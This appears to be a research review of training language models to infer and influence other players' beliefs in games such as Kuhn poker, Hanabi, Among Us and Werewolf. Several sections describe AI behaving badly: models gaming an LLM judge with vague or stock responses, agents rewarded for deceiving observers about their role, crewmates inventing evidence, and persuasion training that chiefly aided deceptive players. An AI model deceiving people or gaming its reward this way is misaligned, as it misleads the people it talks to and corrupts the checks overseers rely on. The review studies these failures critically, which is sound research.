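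Harder questions seem to help too, at least for larger models. In *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 700 questions that experts had checked and made difficult to answer by shortcut. The questions covered desires, emotions and indirect language as well as beliefs. When the reward depended on correct answers but not on the quality of the reasoning, the larger model improved on all six datasets outside its training material, and its average rose from 61.4 to 73.6 per cent. The smaller model improved on three and got worse on the other three, including Hi-ToM.

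Wu and colleagues found that after training with a reward for correct answers, the 8-billion-parameter model still started its reasoning by discussing the multiple-choice options instead of first working out what the characters thought. Human reviewers checked 80 questions and found that the model's final answers were often more accurate than the steps leading to them. Adding rewards for the structure, content and length of the reasoning raised its average score across all eight test sets from 70.0 to 72.7 per cent. The 4-billion-parameter model gained more, rising from 63.3 to 68.8 per cent.

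Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, trained models of up to 14 billion parameters to write an if–then rule before answering. One such rule is that if a barista believes a jug contains oat milk, she will use it for a customer who asked for oat milk. Average accuracy across four datasets was 74.2 per cent, compared with 67.0 per cent for GRPO with free-form reasoning. The test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, so the comparison shows that the format helps but not that the skill transfers. The reward checks only that the rule contains "if" followed by some text, so a model can earn it with a false or irrelevant rule.

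These are all small models by current standards. The evidence about larger ones is indirect because it comes from models trained by reinforcement to reason in general. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that such models cope better when a tester rewords or alters a problem. They attribute this to the models finding the right answer more reliably, not to a new kind of reasoning about minds. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that on three belief benchmarks, including Hi-ToM, reasoning models generally did no better than comparable models without that training. Neither result shows what would happen if someone trained a much larger model on varied belief questions with few shortcuts.

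### From stories to live play

None of the five teams that trained models on these questions tested the models in a live game. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that answering questions may not show whether a model can act on what it infers about others.

A story question names the person to think about, and the story usually states who saw what. In the earlier Werewolf example, Red had to realise that Blue's opinion of Yellow mattered, infer it from Blue's messages, and allow for the possibility that Blue was lying. Red's messages could also change Blue's mind, whereas a model's answer to a story question can't change what Sally believes. *MINDGAMES* makes the related point that players in repeated games need to adapt to a particular opponent, which a single question can't test.

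A player also has to act on the belief it has inferred. Oh and colleagues build on earlier evidence that models can identify a character's belief correctly and still mispredict what the character will do. Training may reduce this problem. Wu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, trained with the answer reward alone, improved from 61.8 to 94.3 per cent on SimpleToM, which tests whether models use what they infer about someone's mind to predict that person's behaviour.

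Jiang and Wang (2026) argue in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* that recognising someone's state, predicting their response and getting a good result need separate tests. Negotiation experiments in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) support that distinction. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on examples of reasoning that inferred the other side's preferences, chose an action and anticipated the reply. This supervised training worked better than training on the actions alone. Skill at predicting the other side's next action was associated with better deals, but skill at inferring its preferences was not.

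## Rewarding correct predictions of an opponent during play

In a live game, the opponent's next move shows whether a prediction was right, and in some training set-ups the opponent also writes down its intentions. A designer can therefore reward correct predictions without labelling anything by hand. But the opponent is usually learning too, so the right answers change during training, and they depend partly on the agent's own moves.

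### The idea in small reinforcement-learning agents

In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) tried this with small neural networks, not language models. In their game, two green agents and a red adversary move around a flat world with two landmarks, one of which is the target. The green agents do well when one of them is close to the target and the adversary is far from it. The green agents can sense a weighted sum of their distances to the target, but the adversary has to work out which landmark is the target by watching them.

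Each agent's network outputs a belief **b** about the hidden facts, such as which landmark is the target, and learns it through an auxiliary loss against the true answers. It also outputs a second-order belief **B**_i, its guess about what agent *i* believes. With *K* agents, the auxiliary reward at each step is

$$r_{\text{ToM}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\text{loss}\big(\mathbf{B}_i,\mathbf{b}^{(i)}\big)$$

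and the total reward is $r_{\text{task}} + \lambda r_{\text{ToM}}$. The auxiliary reward is zero when every guess is perfect and negative otherwise.

Oguntola and colleagues made this a reward instead of a second auxiliary loss because they wanted each agent to predict the others and to behave in ways that make their beliefs predictable, for instance by observing them or communicating. A loss would only improve the guesses, while a reward also changes how the agent moves, because it can earn more reward by going where the others' beliefs are easier to predict. They also kept the reward from altering the part of the network that produces first-order beliefs, so an agent cannot learn to cheat by reporting false beliefs on purpose.

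Whichever side received the prediction reward did better than it did without it. When all agents had first-order beliefs but no prediction reward, the green agents averaged 2.21 and the adversary −15.17 over five training runs. When the green agents received the reward, they scored 2.76 and the adversary scored −17.78. When the adversary received it instead, the green agents scored 1.64 and the adversary scored −14.01. Oguntola and colleagues call these results preliminary. They tested only one simple game and did not report how accurate the second-order beliefs became.

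The adversary may have improved because it learned to read the green agents or, more simply, because it learned to finish sooner. The prediction reward is never positive, so each step adds a penalty, and unlike potential-based rewards, these penalties do not cancel over the game. The adversary can stop them by touching either landmark, which ends the episode. It moved quickly to a landmark with the prediction reward but seemed to drift at random without it. Training another adversary with a fixed penalty per step would help distinguish the two explanations.

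### How Strat-Reasoner scores a prediction

He and colleagues applied the idea to language models in Strat-Reasoner. Two versions of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, play against or with each other, and each learns only from its own seat. On every turn the model reasons freely and then fills in four fields:

- **OpponentIntent:** what the opponent was trying to do with its last move.
- **OpponentPrediction:** what the opponent expects the model to do now.
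- **MyIntent:** what the model itself is trying to do.
- **MyPrediction:** what the opponent will do next.

The opponent fills in the same fields on its own turns. The program compares the model's OpponentIntent with the MyIntent that the opponent wrote a turn earlier, and the model's OpponentPrediction with the opponent's earlier MyPrediction. It also compares the model's MyPrediction with the opponent's next move. The model gets no reward for its own MyIntent, which is used only to check the other player's OpponentIntent.

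The judge is Qwen3-4B without the training. It reads each pair of texts with a short description of the game, but not the full game context, and rates the match from 0 to 1. The score for the turn is the average of the three ratings. To find out whether that score is good for the position, the program samples *M* responses from the same position and normalises their scores as GRPO does. It then adds the result, $A_{\text{cot},t}$, to the advantage from the game itself, with weight ω:

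$$A_{\text{hybrid},t} = A_{\text{return},t} + \omega A_{\text{cot},t}$$

Here $A_{\text{return},t}$ is the game reward from this turn onwards minus the average for that seat across the batch. The prediction score affects only the turn on which the model made the prediction, because He and colleagues argue that good reasoning later in the game is weak evidence of good reasoning on the present turn. Their main experiments used *M* = 2 and ω = 0.2.

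Kuhn poker makes a compact example. The deck has a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player puts in one chip, receives one card and may bet one more chip, and the higher card wins unless someone folds. Suppose B holds the King and checks (passes without betting), hoping to draw a bet. A holds the Jack. In the response that continues the game, A mistakes the check for weakness and bets as a bluff, and B calls. In the other sampled response, A suspects a trap and checks, which would end the round. The texts and scores here are invented:

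| Field | What B wrote or did | A's played response | Score | A's other response | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpponentIntent | "Look weak so that A bets" | "B has a weak card" | 0.1 | "B is hiding a strong card" | 0.9 |
| OpponentPrediction | "A will bet" | "B expects a bet" | 1.0 | "B expects a bet" | 1.0 |
| MyPrediction | Called | "B will fold" | 0.0 | "No move, the round is over" | 0.0 |

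The averages are 0.37 and 0.63, which normalise to −1 and +1. A lost two chips, so if the average return for A's seat is zero, the played response has a hybrid advantage of −2 + 0.2 × (−1) = −2.2. The update lowers the probability of that response slightly more than the loss of chips alone would have.

Scores of 0.63 and 0.62 would also become +1 and −1, so a quirk in the judge's scoring can count as much as a serious misreading.

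The last row shows another problem. A's other response correctly predicted that checking would end the round, but it scored zero because the program compares every sampled response with what B did in the actual game. There, B called a bet that this response never made. When the sampled moves differ, the comparison tends to favour the played response, even if the other one predicted just as well.

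### Effects on play

The table compares Strat-Reasoner with the untrained model and with MARSHAL, an earlier self-play method that does not explicitly model the opponent's reasoning. Both trained models have 4 billion parameters. The scores are normalised averages over more than 500 games, and paired scores are for moving first and moving second.

| Game and opponent | Untrained Qwen3-4B | MARSHAL | Strat-Reasoner |
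|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, equilibrium player | 70.71 / 70.15 | 75.05 / 73.94 | 94.04 / 90.47 |
| Tic-tac-toe, search program with 100 simulations | 65.24 / 69.56 | 73.47 / 81.55 | 90.77 / 81.84 |
| Tic-tac-toe, search program with 1,000 simulations | 66.78 / 68.97 | 76.10 / 81.22 | 77.60 / 73.12 |
| MiniHanabi, cooperative | 58.47 | 77.14 | 80.19 |

Some of the improvement carried over to larger games the models had not trained on. Models trained on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and MiniHanabi played Connect Four, Leduc hold'em and a bigger version of Hanabi respectively. They scored 7 to 13 points higher than the untrained model. They also beat MARSHAL by up to about 5 points, except in the second seat in Leduc hold'em, where MARSHAL led by 69.22 to 66.64.

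The largest gains were in Kuhn poker. They show that the model stopped making mistakes that lowered its score, but they are little evidence that it understood its opponent. The opponent plays a Nash equilibrium, so it has no weakness to exploit, and even a player that understood it perfectly could score no better on average than one that avoided such mistakes.

In tic-tac-toe, He and colleagues also used the weaker search program to decide when to stop training. Against the stronger program, Strat-Reasoner's scores dropped by about 13 points when it moved first and 9 when it moved second, while MARSHAL's hardly changed. This suggests that some of Strat-Reasoner's gain was specific to the weaker program. Strat-Reasoner also trains a separate set of added weights for each seat, while MARSHAL uses the same weights for both, so part of Strat-Reasoner's advantage may come from specialising by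 seat.

Ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) give better evidence about the prediction score. He and colleagues ran them only in MiniHanabi, a small version of a card game in which partners see each other's cards but not their own, and rely on hints. A model that filled in the four fields but received no prediction score did no better than the baselines. Using unnormalised scores made training unstable and reduced performance. So in this game, the written template was not enough, and the reward for matching the other player's reasoning seems to have helped.

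Too strong a prediction reward lowered the team's score. The team finished training with an average of 2.15 points out of 4 at ω = 0.1 and 2.37 at ω = 0.2. At ω = 0.3, its average reached 2.32, then fell to 1.81. He and colleagues suggest that a strong prediction reward makes the model focus on matching its partner's immediate reasoning at the expense of the game. That would be an example of Goodhart's law, but they do not report whether the prediction score kept rising while the game score fell.

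MiniHanabi is also the game where this reward has the best chance of working, because players who understand each other's hints score more points. But in poker, a player who is easy to predict loses chips. Without an ablation in a competitive game, we can't tell how much of the improvement in poker or tic-tac-toe came from rewarding predictions.

He and colleagues also reported only game scores, not prediction accuracy, for both training partners and held-out opponents. The equilibrium player and the search programs don't output intentions, so OpponentIntent and OpponentPrediction can't be checked against them, but a program could have compared MyPrediction with their moves.

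### Ways to score without understanding the opponent

The weaknesses below follow from what the scoring rewards. There is no direct evidence that Strat-Reasoner's training made its models exploit them.

A vague guess can match many intentions. To check the judge, He and colleagues asked six models to compare the guess "Prevent opponent's diagonal" with the intention to place X on a particular corner to block a diagonal. The models scored the match between 0.85 and 1.00, although the guess did not name the corner. The judges agreed well, but a player would have gained little by being more specific. In a sample game, the trained model described its opponent's intent as "To complete a row or diagonal", which would fit most moves in tic-tac-toe.

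The stated intentions that guesses are scored against can also become vague. Suppose B writes "win the game" as its intention every turn. A can then get full marks by guessing the same phrase, and B's own prediction score does not suffer. If both players do this, they can score well on intentions without having inferred anything. The KL penalty discourages large changes in their writing, but it does not specifically prevent vague intentions.

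Even when the opponent writes an informative intention, it may not be the real reason for the move. If both players misread the board in the same way, their texts will still match. The sample game also shows that good play does not require a coherent prediction. The model found a winning move and then predicted that its opponent would block by playing on the same square, although the winning move would have filled that square and ended the game.

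Models can also learn which responses a judge rewards. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run, on reasoning tasks and not games, in which a model's responses collapsed into stock openings such as "Solution" with no reasoning after them. A 72-billion-parameter judge kept rewarding these responses. Strat-Reasoner's judge has the easier task of comparing two short texts, but it is a much smaller model.

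In Strat-Reasoner, A can also make prediction easier by choosing moves that leave B with one sensible reply. For example, a tic-tac-toe player that threatens to complete a line can be fairly sure that its opponent will block. The threat may be good play, but the prediction score is just as high when a move that made no threat would have been better. B gets no direct reward for being predictable to A, since each model learns only from its own turns.

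Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ELIGN*, rewarded predictability directly, again in small reinforcement-learning agents. An agent received a higher reward when the result of its action was close to what its neighbours would have expected, as estimated by the agent's own prediction model. In a cooperative navigation task, one version of this reward raised the average task score from 139.1 to 155.9, because agents could divide up the goals more easily. For competitive tasks, *ELIGN* also tested rewarding agents for defying their adversaries' expectations, which gave the best results in all but one of those tasks. Predictability can therefore help an agent working with partners but hurt it against adversaries. Strat-Reasoner uses the same prediction reward in both kinds of game, so only the task reward can teach a poker player to stay hard to predict.

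An agent may also learn to predict only simple opponents. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) rewarded a language model mainly for predicting its opponent's moves in hide-and-seek. The model scored highly against a player that repeats winning moves and switches after losses, but it lost to GPT-5.4.

A more basic limitation is that Strat-Reasoner requires a single guess, but good play often depends on a probability. Suppose A holds the Queen in Kuhn poker and B bets. B always bets with the King and bets with the Jack a fraction *b* of the time, so the chance that B is bluffing is *b*/(1 + *b*). Calling risks one chip to win three, so it is profitable on average if that chance is above 25 per cent, which means *b* is above one third.

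If *b* is 0.2, the chance of a bluff is about 17 per cent and A should fold. If *b* is 0.6, it is about 38 per cent and A should call. In both cases the King is the more likely card, so A's best guess is that B is betting on a strong card. A can therefore earn the maximum reward for its guesses without learning *b*, which should decide whether it calls or folds.

### Scoring a belief by the move that follows

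*EpiAgent* (2026) describes a reward that can account for probabilities and needs no judge. Its agent, based on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, first writes down what kind of opponent it thinks it faces, then chooses an action with that belief in its context. The games are price bargaining and a five-round version of Kuhn poker. At the start of each game, the program secretly assigns each player a persona, such as a patient or urgent bargainer, or a poker player who bluffs too often.

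The reward for a belief $\hat z$ is the log-probability of what the agent observes next:

$$r_{\text{pred}} = \log p(o_{t+1}\mid h_t, a_t, z, \hat z)$$

where $h_t$ is the history, $a_t$ the agent's action and *z* its own private information. The same language model computes this probability, and the program adjusts it for the length of the observation. Suppose the opponent bets. If the model gives that bet a probability of 0.7 when told that the opponent is aggressive and 0.2 when told that it is cautious, the first belief earns ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36 and the second earns ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61. The true persona is not needed to calculate the reward. Training alternates between ten updates that use this reward to improve the beliefs and ten that use the task reward to improve the actions, with an added bonus for varied actions.

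The ablation in *EpiAgent* covers bargaining and Kuhn poker, a competitive game. In one version, the agent wrote beliefs but training applied only to its actions. This version's average reward was 0.204 as a seller, compared with 0.321 for the full method, and 0.031 in Kuhn poker, compared with 0.091. The full method did better against nine of the ten opponents across the two games.

The most useful experiment replaced the trained agent's beliefs about its opponent during play. As a buyer, the agent averaged 0.009 with a random persona, 0.160 with its own belief and 0.197 with the true persona. The order was the same for sellers and for both seats in poker. This shows that the beliefs affected the agent's actions and that better beliefs generally led to better results, which game scores alone cannot show. Some differences were small, however. Sellers averaged 0.406 with random beliefs and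 0.429 with their own, a gap smaller than the reported standard deviation of 0.031.

*EpiAgent* also reports that the agent identified its opponent's persona more accurately as training went on. The test opponent was a prompted model that had not taken part in training, so the improvement is some evidence of transfer. But that opponent used the same base model and the same short list of personas, which the agent's instructions describe. Each persona also stays fixed throughout a game, so the test does not show whether the agent would revise its belief if an opponent changed its style.

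This reward may also have loopholes. In bargaining, the next observation includes a written message, and a belief can make that message more probable by describing its likely wording instead of the opponent's motives. The belief also influences the agent's action, so it can increase the reward by leading to a move whose reply is easy to predict. The experiment with replaced beliefs makes it unlikely that the beliefs served only to earn reward, but it cannot show how much of the prediction reward came from these loopholes.

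Other methods with similar aims get the right answers from different sources. In *ToMPO*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for games in which players choose whom to form links with and how much effort to contribute. The method rewards the model for choosing the same links as OpenAI's o3 model chose in the same situation. It does not score predictions of other players, despite its full name, Theory of Mind Policy Optimization. A model can therefore earn the reward by imitating o3's choices without working out what the other players will do. The collective payoff per round was higher than with GRPO in all four test settings, such as 1.34 against 0.99 in one and 0.25 against 0.11 in another.

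*Sharing Minds during MARL Training for Enhanced Cooperative LLM Agents* is closer to Strat-Reasoner. In two-player Hanabi, its method uses a rewritten version of one player's hidden reasoning as the correct answers for the other player's inferences. With LLaMA-2-7B, this improved the game score and reduced the amount of play needed for training. The model's inferences about its partner also became more accurate, and the skill carried over to partners from outside its self-play. Because Hanabi is cooperative, those partners had an incentive to make their intentions easy to read.

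## Rewarding changes in other players' beliefs

In a game that depends on discussion, an agent has to persuade other players as well as predict their votes. A designer can train for this by measuring what listeners believe or do before and after a message and rewarding the speaker for the difference. How well this works depends largely on the listeners, including whether they can learn to ignore a message that doesn't help them.

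### Rewarding influence in small agents

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded small reinforcement-learning agents, not language models, for affecting what other agents did. Agent *k*'s influence reward is

$$c^k = \sum_{j\neq k} \text{KL}\Big(p(a^j\mid a^k,s^j)\,\Big\|\,\sum_{\tilde a^k} p(a^j\mid \tilde a^k,s^j)\,p(\tilde a^k\mid s^j)\Big)$$

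The first distribution gives the probability of each of agent *j*'s actions, given what *k* did and what *j* can see. The second is a counterfactual distribution that averages over all the actions *k* might have taken, weighted by how likely each one was. The reward is large when *k*'s actual action made *j* behave differently from how *j* would have behaved on average.

Suppose *k* either moves or waits, with equal probability, and *j* goes north with probability 0.9 if *k* moves and 0.1 if *k* waits. On average *j* goes north half the time, so *k* earns 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 for moving. If *j* ignored *k*, *j* would be equally likely to go north whether *k* moved or waited, and *k* would earn nothing.

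The agents played two games in which they shared a limited supply of apples. Groups trained with the influence reward did better than groups trained without it. One agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so its neighbours could infer from its movement that there was an apple they couldn't see.

The formula also rewards harmful influence, such as blocking a corridor so that a neighbour has to change its path. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can be uncooperative, but argue that rewarding influence through messages avoids the problem. Their listeners choose actions using a policy trained only on the task reward, so they can learn to ignore messages that don't help them. Consistent with this, agents that responded more to messages also earned more reward in both games, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.34. But a liar loses influence this way only if it meets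 the same listeners again.

### Rewarding an agent for hiding its role

The influence reward has no preferred direction. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) used a method they call Bayesian belief manipulation, which rewarded small reinforcement-learning agents for moving other players' beliefs away from the truth. In their game, one red player tries to find and kill a general, four blue players try to drag the general to safety, and a green player cuts wood. Players can't talk, and blue players can't see who is on which team, so they have to judge roles from actions.

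The red player's auxiliary reward for an action *a* is −log ρ, where

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_*(a\mid h)}{\sum_z \pi_z(a\mid h)\,P(z)}$$

The numerator is the probability that a player with the agent's true role would take this action. The denominator is the probability an observer would give the action, averaged over the roles *z* it considers possible and weighted by its current belief *P*(*z*) in each. The history *h* is what the observer thinks the agent has seen.

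Suppose a blue player thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the agent is red. If red players would walk away from the trees with probability 0.6 and others with probability 0.1, the denominator is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, so ρ = 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. When the agent walks away, the blue player's belief that it is red should triple to 60 per cent, and the agent's reward is −ln 3 ≈ −1.10. An action that is a third as likely from a red player as the blue player expected from the agent would earn +1.10.

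Because ρ is the observer's new belief divided by its old one, the intermediate beliefs cancel when the logarithms are added. If the observer followed Bayes' rule and there were no discounting, the total over a game would be the log of the ratio of its first belief to its last. So the agent earns this reward for ending the game unsuspected, whether or not it has killed the general.

The agent can't read an observer's beliefs, so a separate network estimates them, along with what the observer thinks the agent has seen. This second-order estimate matters because the same action can look different to different observers. Shooting the general reveals a red player to an observer who knows the general is there, but may look harmless to one who doesn't.

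The reward affected blue players' beliefs more than the game results. Over four training runs per condition, blue players gave the true roles an average probability of 0.707 against ordinary red players and 0.617 against deceptive ones, though the confidence intervals overlap. A blue player that knew only its own role and the size of each team would give them 0.659, so blue players were less accurate after watching the deceptive agents than they would have been without watching any play. But the red player's score rose only from −8.71 to −7.21, on a scale where a win is +10 and a loss is −10.

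*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) tested the same reward in small agents and found no benefit. In the game with the general, the red player won 4.7 per cent of games with the reward and 10.1 per cent without it. In Avalon, the figures were 24.3 and 34.3 per cent. Sane and colleagues suggest that an agent that hides its role at every step behaves so cautiously that observers notice. The win rates can't confirm this explanation. Neither gap is much larger than its standard error, so the evidence that the reward does harm is weak. In their method, the task reward determines whether an agent should hide or reveal its role.

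### Learning to listen and speak in Among Us

Sarkar and colleagues applied a belief reward to language models that speak freely. In their version of Among Us, four crewmates and one impostor move between rooms. The crewmates try to finish their tasks while the impostor tries to kill them without being seen. When a player reports a body, each living player speaks twice, in up to 20 tokens each time, and then everyone votes. The crewmates win if they finish all their tasks or vote out the impostor. Players have seen things that can support or contradict a claim, such as who was leaving the room where the body lay.

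Before the discussion and between messages, the game program asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for and reads the probability of each answer. These answers don't affect the game, but they provide the measured beliefs for training. Crewmates learn to listen through an auxiliary loss:

$$L_{\text{listen}} = -\log \pi(q\mid\tau)$$

Here *q* is a vote for the true impostor, and τ is everything the crewmate has seen, done and heard so far. The loss also applies before anyone has spoken, so a crewmate learns to draw conclusions from what it sees as well as from what others say.

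They learn to speak through an auxiliary reward:

$$B_t = \sum_{k} \pi^k(q\mid\tau_t^k) \qquad\qquad r_t = B_t - B_{t'}$$

$B_t$ is the living crewmates' total belief in the true impostor after the message, and $B_{t'}$ is that total before it, as in the earlier example of a speaker who is rewarded for repairing confusion. The total includes the speaker's own belief, so a message that raises only that belief also earns a reward.

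Crewmates also receive a task reward for winning and smaller rewards for completing tasks. Impostors train on the task reward and the speaking reward with its sign reversed, so they receive more reward when crewmates become less sure of the truth. All players use a 1.5-billion-parameter version of RWKV, a recurrent language model. A recurrent model carries forward a fixed-size summary of the past, which keeps the computation needed for each new token constant. This helps because one player's record of a game can reach tens of thousands of tokens.

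### How much the speaking reward added

Without reinforcement learning, crewmates won less than 20 per cent of games, even when they used a 7-billion-parameter version of RWKV. Training on the task reward alone helped a lot, but the models remained poor at identifying the impostor. Even a model that had already learned to do this by training on the listening loss soon lost the ability and voted for every player with equal probability.

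Adding the listening loss to reinforcement learning produced another large improvement. The full method, which also includes the speaking reward, won about twice as often as reinforcement learning on the task reward alone. Sarkar and colleagues describe the extra gain from the speaking reward as relatively small, because models trained without it already shared their suspicions in discussion and benefited from better listeners.

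Even that small gain may not come entirely from the speaking reward. The listening loss, which trains agents to identify the impostor, had a weight of 3.0 in the full method but 0.1 in the version without the speaking reward, because the weight strongly affected stability. Isolating the speaking reward's effect would require comparing the versions with equal weights, or with the best weight for each.

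These tests used an impostor that did not learn. In a harder test, crewmates and impostors trained in turn against earlier versions of each other. The crewmates' win rate settled between 0.51 and 0.56, depending on the training run. The impostors learned to accuse someone else and to talk like crewmates. Crewmates who hadn't seen the murder tended to support whatever others claimed, so they sometimes helped the impostor.

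### Invented evidence

Trained crewmates accused players by name and supported their accusations with apparent observations, such as "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)" when the body was in that room. They often made this evidence up. In one sample game, the body was Purple's, but Green claimed that Red had killed Blue, who was alive and taking part in the discussion. Blue accused Red anyway in its next message, and the group voted out Red, who was the impostor.

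Invented evidence is the failure in this study most closely connected to the belief reward. The speaker gets more reward when listeners become surer of the true impostor, whatever convinced them. The listening loss doesn't correct this, because it trains crewmates to trust messages that help them name the impostor, including false stories about the true impostor. Crewmates learn distrust from a false story only when it points to an innocent player. The safeguard that Jaques and colleagues described therefore protects listeners from messages that don't help them name the impostor, but not from false messages that do.

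Still, the belief reward may not be the only cause of the invented evidence. A convincing lie about the impostor helps crewmates win, so the task reward encourages it too, and untrained models already invented details about the game. Sarkar and colleagues don't report how often crewmates invented evidence without the speaking reward. They also leave open whether the false claims came from the small model's poor recall or would persist in larger models. Green's claim looks more like confusion than strategy, since everyone could see that Blue was still talking. Sarkar and colleagues offer no fix, but they recommend research on optimising for truthfulness.

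### Silence, lost language and stray actions

When all the crewmates learned together, some teams produced only line breaks on their turns to speak. The impostor was then the only player who said anything, and everyone voted for the speaker. Some teams also learned to wait in the starting room, where they could witness a murder or vote out anyone who left. These conventions won almost every game in the first round of self-play, but they would fail against an impostor that stayed silent or with a crewmate that hadn't learned them.

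Joint training caused this. A shared convention is an effective way to win when all the partners learn it together and the impostor doesn't, so even the task reward favours it. The belief reward would not have prevented this and might have reinforced it. Suppose three crewmates are alive, and each thinks the three other players are equally likely to be the impostor. If silence shows that a player is a crewmate, one crewmate's silence lets the other two rule it out, and each raises its probability for the real impostor from one third to one half. The silent player receives a reward of about 0.33.

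To prevent this, Sarkar and colleagues trained one crewmate only to listen, then froze it. That crewmate kept talking, so the others could no longer identify the impostor by voting for whoever spoke.

When the KL penalty was too weak, all the models trained with reinforcement learning drifted out of English within a few iterations, produced random tokens and stopped improving. This happened with and without the belief reward, and careful tuning of the penalty prevented it.

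The models also used action tokens in conversation. Each action in the game, such as going north, has its own token, and rewarding good actions made those tokens more probable everywhere, including in discussions. A world-modelling loss counteracted this by training the model to predict its next observation:

$$L_{\text{world}} = -\log \pi(o_{t+1}\mid\tau_t,a_t)$$

This preserved the model's ability to write ordinary text and made messages resemble the game's own descriptions of events, which helped other players understand them. The change may also have made invented evidence more convincing, because a false sighting would look just like a real one.

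### Rewarding the reply a speaker wants

*Leading the Follower* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also rewards persuasion, but it scores the next player's likely reply instead of its belief. A large commercial model drafts a message, and a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, learns to rewrite it more persuasively. They tested this in Werewolf, Avalon and One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a short version of Werewolf in which some players secretly swap roles.

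For each turn in training, the large model writes one reply that the speaker would like to hear from the next player, $\hat u^+$, and one that it would not, $\hat u^-$. A rewritten message *u* then earns

$$R(u) = \log P_F(\hat u^+\mid u) - \log P_F(\hat u^-\mid u)$$

where the probabilities also depend on the rules and the conversation so far. The real listener is a commercial model whose token probabilities are unavailable, so a frozen copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct stands in for it. The stand-in also receives the listener's true role, which the speaker doesn't know.

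Suppose the speaker wants the reply "I agree, Player 3 is suspicious" and wants to avoid "Your accusation makes you look like the werewolf." If one rewrite of the speaker's draft gives these replies log-probabilities of −12 and −15, its reward is the difference, 3. If another rewrite gives them −10 and −16, its reward is 6. GRPO compares eight rewrites of the same draft, all scored against the same two replies.

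This training uses no task reward. The rewriter learns from 4,000 turns taken from recorded games, and nobody plays out the rest of the game with the new message. Winning therefore affects the training only through the large model's judgement of which reply would help. If that judgement is wrong, the rewriter learns to elicit the wrong reply.

In the main test, Zhang, Ye and colleagues ran 500 matches of each game and drew the agent for each seat at random from a pool. The table gives percentage win rates, with and without the trained rewriter, for ReAct, a simple method that prompts a model to reason before acting, and for a stronger agent in each game.

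| Game and side | ReAct | ReAct with rewriter | Stronger agent | Stronger agent with rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf, overall | 35.4 | 38.8 | 39.0 | 44.1 |
| Werewolf, villagers | 17.9 | 21.9 | 25.3 | 28.3 |
| Werewolf, werewolves | 79.3 | 81.1 | 73.2 | 83.6 |
| Avalon, overall | 49.1 | 55.6 | 57.7 | 60.6 |
| Avalon, good side | 70.9 | 72.4 | 77.9 | 77.9 |
| Avalon, evil side | 16.3 | 30.3 | 27.3 | 34.6 |
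| One Night, overall | 43.6 | 44.3 | 48.9 | 50.8 |
| One Night, villagers | 56.5 | 61.0 | 54.5 | 54.5 |
| One Night, werewolf | 40.2 | 39.1 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

All six overall win rates rose, but none of the gains is as large as two standard errors. Each agent appeared only about 380 to 600 times per game, so the standard error of an overall gap is at least 3 points. The clearest gain is on Avalon's evil side, where ReAct with the rewriter won almost twice as often as ReAct alone. The rewriter made almost no difference on the good side, so in this game the reward mainly helped the players who needed to deceive.

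The effect was larger when every member of a team used the rewriter. Against ReAct opponents, the villagers' win rate in Werewolf rose from 18 to 50 per cent, and the evil side's win rate in Avalon rose from 16 to 48 per cent, over 50 matches each. Prompting Llama-3-8B-Instruct to make the drafts more persuasive, without training, raised these win rates to only 20 and 18 per cent, so most of the gain came from the reward.

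Rewarding only the desired reply kept most of the benefit. In the same test for Werewolf, the average win rate across both sides was 49 per cent without the rewriter, 63 per cent with a reward for the desired reply alone, and 68 per cent with a penalty for the undesired reply as well. Penalising only the undesired reply gave 48 per cent. The penalty may have had no effect by itself because a message can make one particular reply less likely just by changing the subject.

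### Does the stand-in predict real listeners?

Neither version of the work tests this directly. Such a test would show real listeners different messages from the same point in a game, record their replies, and check whether the stand-in had ranked the messages correctly. Without that test, a high reward shows only that a message would have persuaded the stand-in.

*The Stackelberg Speaker* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the work, comes closest. It compares the replies that listeners gave in Werewolf with the replies the speaker wanted, using the similarity of their text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). Average similarity rose from 0.53 before training to 0.73 after three passes through the data. The listeners were not copies of the stand-in, so some of what the rewriter learned carried over to them. But two replies about the same player can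 have similar embeddings even if one supports an accusation and the other rejects it, so the measure may partly reflect a shared topic.

This version also changed the stand-in to a 72-billion-parameter model and used three desired and three undesired replies. With the rewriter, the stronger agents won 44.7 per cent of games in Werewolf, 61.3 in Avalon and 51.5 in One Night, all within a point of the earlier results. One might expect a more capable stand-in to predict listeners better, so either the small one was already good enough or accurate prediction matters less than the method assumes. The rewriter's base model changed too, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the larger stand-in.

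The benefit depended on which model played the game. When every player on Avalon's evil side used the rewriter, ReAct's win rate rose from 16 to 50 per cent with Gemini-2.5-Flash but only from 16 to 20 per cent with GPT-5. GPT-5's drafts may have left less to improve, or GPT-5 listeners may be harder to persuade.

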